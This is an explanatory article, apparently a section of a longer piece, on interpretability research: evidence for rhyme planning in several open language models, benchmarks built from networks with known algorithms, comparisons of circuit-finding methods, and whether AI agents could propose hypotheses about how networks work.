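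"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports features for planned words in only about half of the poems investigated. Either the replacement model, which stands in for the language model during analysis, lacks features for the other planned words, or the language model doesn't always plan. In the second case, the original guess that it chooses a rhyme only at the end of the line would be right for some poems.

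The first hypothesis about the couplet was too simple, because researchers expected less organization than they found. In arithmetic, by contrast, they had expected an orderly procedure and found rough rules working in parallel. Researchers therefore can't correct their first guesses just by assuming that networks are cruder than people.

With this method, training a substitute takes days on high-end hardware even for a modest-sized model, and understanding a prompt of a few dozen words takes a few hours of human work. The tracing also can't explain why a head attends where it does, because the substitute copies the original model's attention patterns. Some of the checks can't fail, because an intervention's effects on features in the edited layers always agree with the traced diagram. Lindsey and colleagues therefore put the most weight on changes in what the model writes.

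### Do other models plan at the line break?

In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) used a much simpler method to look for rhyme planning in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They averaged a model's activations over 85 first lines with one rhyme and over 85 with another, and took the difference between the two averages. They multiplied this difference by 1.5 and added it to the residual stream at a single token.

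Intervening at the last word of the first line to change the rhyme made nearly all the models switch to the new rhyme about as often as they normally rhymed at all. This isn't strong evidence of planning, because that word determines the rhyme, and a model could look back at it when it needs to rhyme. Intervening at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

They also tested whether the middle of the second line leads up to the rhyme. They removed the first line and the last word of the second, and asked the model to fill in the missing word without knowing that it should rhyme. All the models chose a word with the original rhyme more often than chance. The result also held for lines written after the intervention, where the first line kept its topic but the target rhyme was different, so the topic alone can't explain it. Even models that don't rely on the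 line break therefore seem to write towards a rhyme, which counts against pure improvisation.

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) trained linear probes to predict the rhyme word that a model would later write. In the largest Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models they tested, the probes did much better at the line break than at the first few words after it. From these results alone, a researcher might have wrongly concluded that all three models work like Haiku.

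They then replaced the activations at the line break with those from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma 3 27B, 63% of the new lines used the other rhyme at the best layer. In Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B, almost none did at any layer. The 63% is an average over only five pairs of prompts, with results from 40% to 90%, but the contrast with the other two models is clear. Llama's activations at the line break encode the rhyme, but the model keeps using the rhyme word itself.

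Ma and Rui also found how the rhyme reaches the line break in Gemma 3 27B. Swapping the output of any single attention head had no measurable effect, and swapping the three heads that attended most strongly to the rhyme word had almost none. Swapping the top five changed the rhyme in 46% of the lines. A researcher who tested one head at a time would have missed the mechanism, as with the backup heads in GPT-2 small.

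### Networks built to follow a known algorithm

When a network has learned from data, researchers can check an interpretability method only against other methods or human judgement. They can also build a network whose algorithm they already know and test the method on that. Tracr, a tool from 2023, builds such networks by translating a program into the weights of a transformer. But most weights and activations in these networks are zero, so a method that works on them might fail on networks that learned from data.

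In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained more realistic networks to follow known algorithms. During training, they made the same swaps in the algorithm and in the corresponding parts of the network, and penalized any difference between the outputs. Parts of the network that should not matter could still learn to influence the answer, so they also swapped activations in those parts and penalized any change in the output. Of the 86 networks in the collection, 85 follow programs written for Tracr and one follows a simplified version of the circuit for Mary and John.

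They used 16 of the program-based networks and the one for Mary and John to compare five automatic methods for finding circuits. ACDC, which removes connections one at a time and keeps those that matter, clearly beat a method that learns which components to switch off. An earlier comparison, which used circuits found by people, had not shown a clear difference between the two. Another method needs less compute because it estimates the effect of each removal from gradients. Its basic form did poorly, but a version that refines the estimate in several steps came close to ACDC.

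The 2025 benchmark from Mueller and colleagues includes one network of this kind, trained on the Mary and John task. For natural models, it measures how closely circuits of various sizes reproduce the model's behaviour. The table shows some methods' results on both measures. For the known circuit, the score is the chance that a method ranks a real connection above an irrelevant one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. For GPT-2 small, the score is the distance between the circuits' behaviour and the model's on the same task, so 0 is best.

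| How the method scores a connection | Known circuit: higher is better | GPT-2 small: lower is better |
|---|---|---|
| Swaps in activations from another input, one connection at a time | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Estimates the effect of that swap from gradients | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| Refines the estimate in steps, varying the input | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| Refines the estimate in steps, varying the activations | 0.81 | 0.03 |
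| Estimates the effect of replacing activations with an average | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| Assigns random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 |

Real swaps found the circuits that best matched GPT-2 small, but did worse than random scores on the known circuit. Averages did almost the reverse. The researchers ran the real swaps on fewer examples because the swaps are slow, which may partly explain the results. The two columns also concern different networks, and one known circuit is too few to rank the methods. Still, the table gives little reason to assume that the method with the most faithful circuits also finds the true circuit.

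### When the benchmark has a human framing

The other half of the benchmark tests how well methods find a given variable inside a model. Distributed alignment search did best. Features from sparse autoencoders, which researchers train to break activations into many rarely active parts, did no better than raw neurons. This is a poor result for finding features without naming them first, but the test only measures whether features match a variable that researchers chose. The main advantage of that practice is that it can reveal something researchers didn't expect, as it did in the rhyme case.

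For addition, the variable was the carried 1. In the benchmark's example, the base is 17 + 25 and the source is 30 + 47. Replacing the base's carry with the source's should turn 42 into 32, because the units of 30 + 47 don't produce a carry. Distributed alignment search produced the predicted answers 65% of the time at its best layer in Llama 3.1 8B. In Gemma 2 2B, it scored 35%, and three other methods scored 43–44%. A low score could mean that the methods failed to find the carry or that the models don't use one. The benchmark can't distinguish these explanations, but the work on angles and two-path addition makes the second quite plausible for Llama.

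High scores can also be misleading. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition based on this benchmark, in which four teams submitted ten methods. Methods that used nonlinear maps made the largest gains in finding variables. Given what Sutter and colleagues found about such maps, part of the gain may come from the map computing the variables itself rather than finding them in the network.

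Averaging the scores of several methods helped find circuits, as did discarding connections whose effect changed sign from one sample of examples to another. These are sensible remedies for unstable circuits, but the published results don't include the submitted methods' scores on the network with the known circuit.

### Can machines propose the hypotheses?

These programs automate the search for parts of a network, but people still supply the algorithm or the variables. Singh and colleagues' automated search for neuron rules in Othello-GPT also used predefined questions about each square, so automation sped up the search only after someone had found the right variable.

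An AI agent could propose hypotheses as well as test them, but its first guesses might be the same as people's. Haiku, for example, described its own addition as carrying the one, so a language model asked how another network adds would probably suggest that first. This is an inference from one model's account of itself, and an agent could still correct its guess by running interventions. The risk of keeping a wrong guess is greatest if the agent also designs the tests, because it may test only for variables it has already thought of.

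The missing comparison of research practices could be made with networks whose algorithms are known. An organizer could give several teams the same networks, assign each team a practice, and record how long it took and whether the answer was right. However, on the InterpBench networks, a team that started by asking how a person would solve the task would often be right, although this practice often failed elsewhere. The algorithms in these networks are programs, 26 of them written by GPT-4, so their variables are the kind a programmer would choose. A fairer test would use networks that learned their own algorithms, but someone would first have to establish what those algorithms are.
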